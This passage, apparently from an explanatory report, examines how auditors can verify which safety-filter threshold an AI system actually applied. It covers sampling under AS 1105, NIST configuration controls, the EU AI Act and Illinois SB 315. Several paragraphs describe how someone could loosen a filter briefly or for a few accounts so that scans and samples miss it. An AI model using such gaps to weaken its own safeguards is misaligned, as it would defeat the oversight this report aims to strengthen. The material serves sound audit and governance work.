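In the last row, the auditor would probably find 60 matching requests even if the filter had been off for the whole minute. At a million requests a day, about 700 requests would go through unfiltered in that minute. Someone who loosens a filter on purpose can also keep the change brief, or limit it to a few accounts, so that few people notice.

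The auditor is more likely to find a mismatch if she chooses requests deliberately. She might pick requests from the night of an incident, from servers that started during a flag-service outage and from accounts in special groups. AS 1105 allows this for items that are suspicious or especially prone to error, but the auditor can't project the results to all requests. If she checks 200 suspicious requests and they all match, the 4.9% bound doesn't change.

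The auditor can also test every request. AS 1105 gives automation as one reason to examine every item, and comparing a recorded threshold with a log is easy to automate. A script that checked every request would find the 60-second override if the servers recorded the value they applied. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), which auditors use for US government systems, clarifies its requirement for documentation about automated audit tools. An auditor who relies on such a script should likewise keep the script and its output so that others can check her work.

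This test requires complete request records, so the auditor needs to compare them with a count from another source. Suppose the load balancer counted 365,000,000 requests in a year, but the servers' records cover only 364,087,500. The missing 912,500 requests are exactly 1/400 of the total. In a fleet of 400 servers, that might mean that one server never recorded its settings, and the auditor should check that server first.

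If the company kept no record of the settings behind each request, the auditor can test today's servers but not last March's requests.

### NIST's configuration controls

Many organisations manage system settings using two documents from NIST, the US standards institute. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of controls, and *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128, 2011) explains how to carry out the ones that concern configuration. Both were written before prompts were a common production setting, but they work fairly well for a setting such as a safety threshold.

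| Control in SP 800-53 | Requirement | Example for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Keep a current, documented baseline | The repository lists 0.80 |
| CM-3 | Review, document and keep records of controlled changes | A reviewer approves the move from 0.85 to 0.80 |
| CM-3(7) | Review changes to find unauthorised ones | An employee looks for console edits without approval |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Only two people can edit the threshold in the console |
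| CM-6 | Document and approve deviations from the chosen settings | The 0.95 for security researchers has an approved exception |
| CM-8 | Keep an inventory of all components | The list includes every server that runs the filter |

A company can follow the catalogue and still have an incomplete log, because the catalogue leaves many choices open. Under CM-3, the company decides which types of change need control, so it could include software releases and leave out prompts. CM-3(7) has a blank for how often to review changes, and a company could fill in "once a year". CM-3(1) comes closest to requiring a complete log, as it calls for automated tools to "document all changes to the system". But CM-3(1) and CM-3(7) are both enhancements, which add to a basic control and don't apply to every system.

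Signatures have a narrower role. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces CM-14, a control that blocks the installation of chosen software and firmware unless it has a valid signature. The control wouldn't stop someone from editing a threshold in a console, because that doesn't involve installing anything.

SP 800-128 calls changes made outside the process "not uncommon". It tells system owners to identify every source of change and to bring unscheduled changes into the process afterwards. If staff discover an unauthorised change, they should check audit records and interview whoever made it. A change request stays open until someone has confirmed that the change was deployed without problems, a step that Knight's technicians didn't have.

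The guide's monitoring starts from production and checks it against the record. Staff check that the existing configuration is identical to the approved baseline, and scan for components that aren't in the inventory. In one of the guide's examples, a scan would reveal that a technician had installed a patch and forgotten to update the baseline. According to the guide, automation is the only practical way to do this for large systems. Argo CD and Flux automate it for Kubernetes. Scans can miss short overrides, so the guide's separate advice to search audit records for unauthorised changes is also important.

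### What AI laws ask for

The EU AI Act comes fairly close to requiring evidence of what ran. Article 12 will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. But it lists minimum contents for these records only for certain biometric identification systems, and the list doesn't include safety thresholds. Annex IV requires the provider to describe relevant changes it makes to the system, but an auditor would still have to test that description.

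The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies that sign its safety and security chapter to write a safety framework and a report on each model. These documents describe evaluations and safeguards, but a company could describe its content filter accurately without showing which threshold a given server applied.

Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring independent audits of some AI developers. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. It does not cover an insurer that runs a chatbot on a rented model.

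From 1 January 2028, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each year an independent auditor must examine whether the developer complied. The first audit is due to begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later.

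The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the Act as a move from documenting processes to showing that they work as intended. Its wording partly supports this interpretation. The Act doesn't mention prompts, safety filter settings or running configuration, but if a developer's framework promises a particular filter, the auditor has to consider whether the developer kept that promise.

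Suppose the developer promises in its framework to block answers about making biological weapons that score 0.80 or higher. One auditor reads the framework, interviews staff and finds 0.80 in the signed repository. Another samples production requests and traces the threshold applied to each one back to the log. The Act gives the second auditor a good basis for seeking this data, since she must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may restrict copying and require her to work on its premises, so she might have to run her comparison script there.

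It is less clear whether the first auditor did enough. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but doesn't name any. Auditors who followed AS 1105 could hardly rely on the repository without testing its completeness. Under the Act, auditors also need only determine whether the developer "substantially complied" and whether any deviations were material, so an auditor might find a 60-second override and decide it wasn't important enough to report.

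Outsiders may be able to tell from the published report which kind of audit took place. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer can redact trade secrets and security details, which might include the description of how she sampled production.

The Act requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. It sets no similar period for change logs or for records of the settings behind each request. If a developer deleted those records after 30 days, its auditor would be unable to trace about 11 months of the year.

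Employees might know about an override that no record shows. The Act's anonymous reporting process includes monthly updates for the person who made the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But the process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An operations engineer who saw a colleague loosen a filter may not be covered, although she could still have rights under the state's general whistleblower law.
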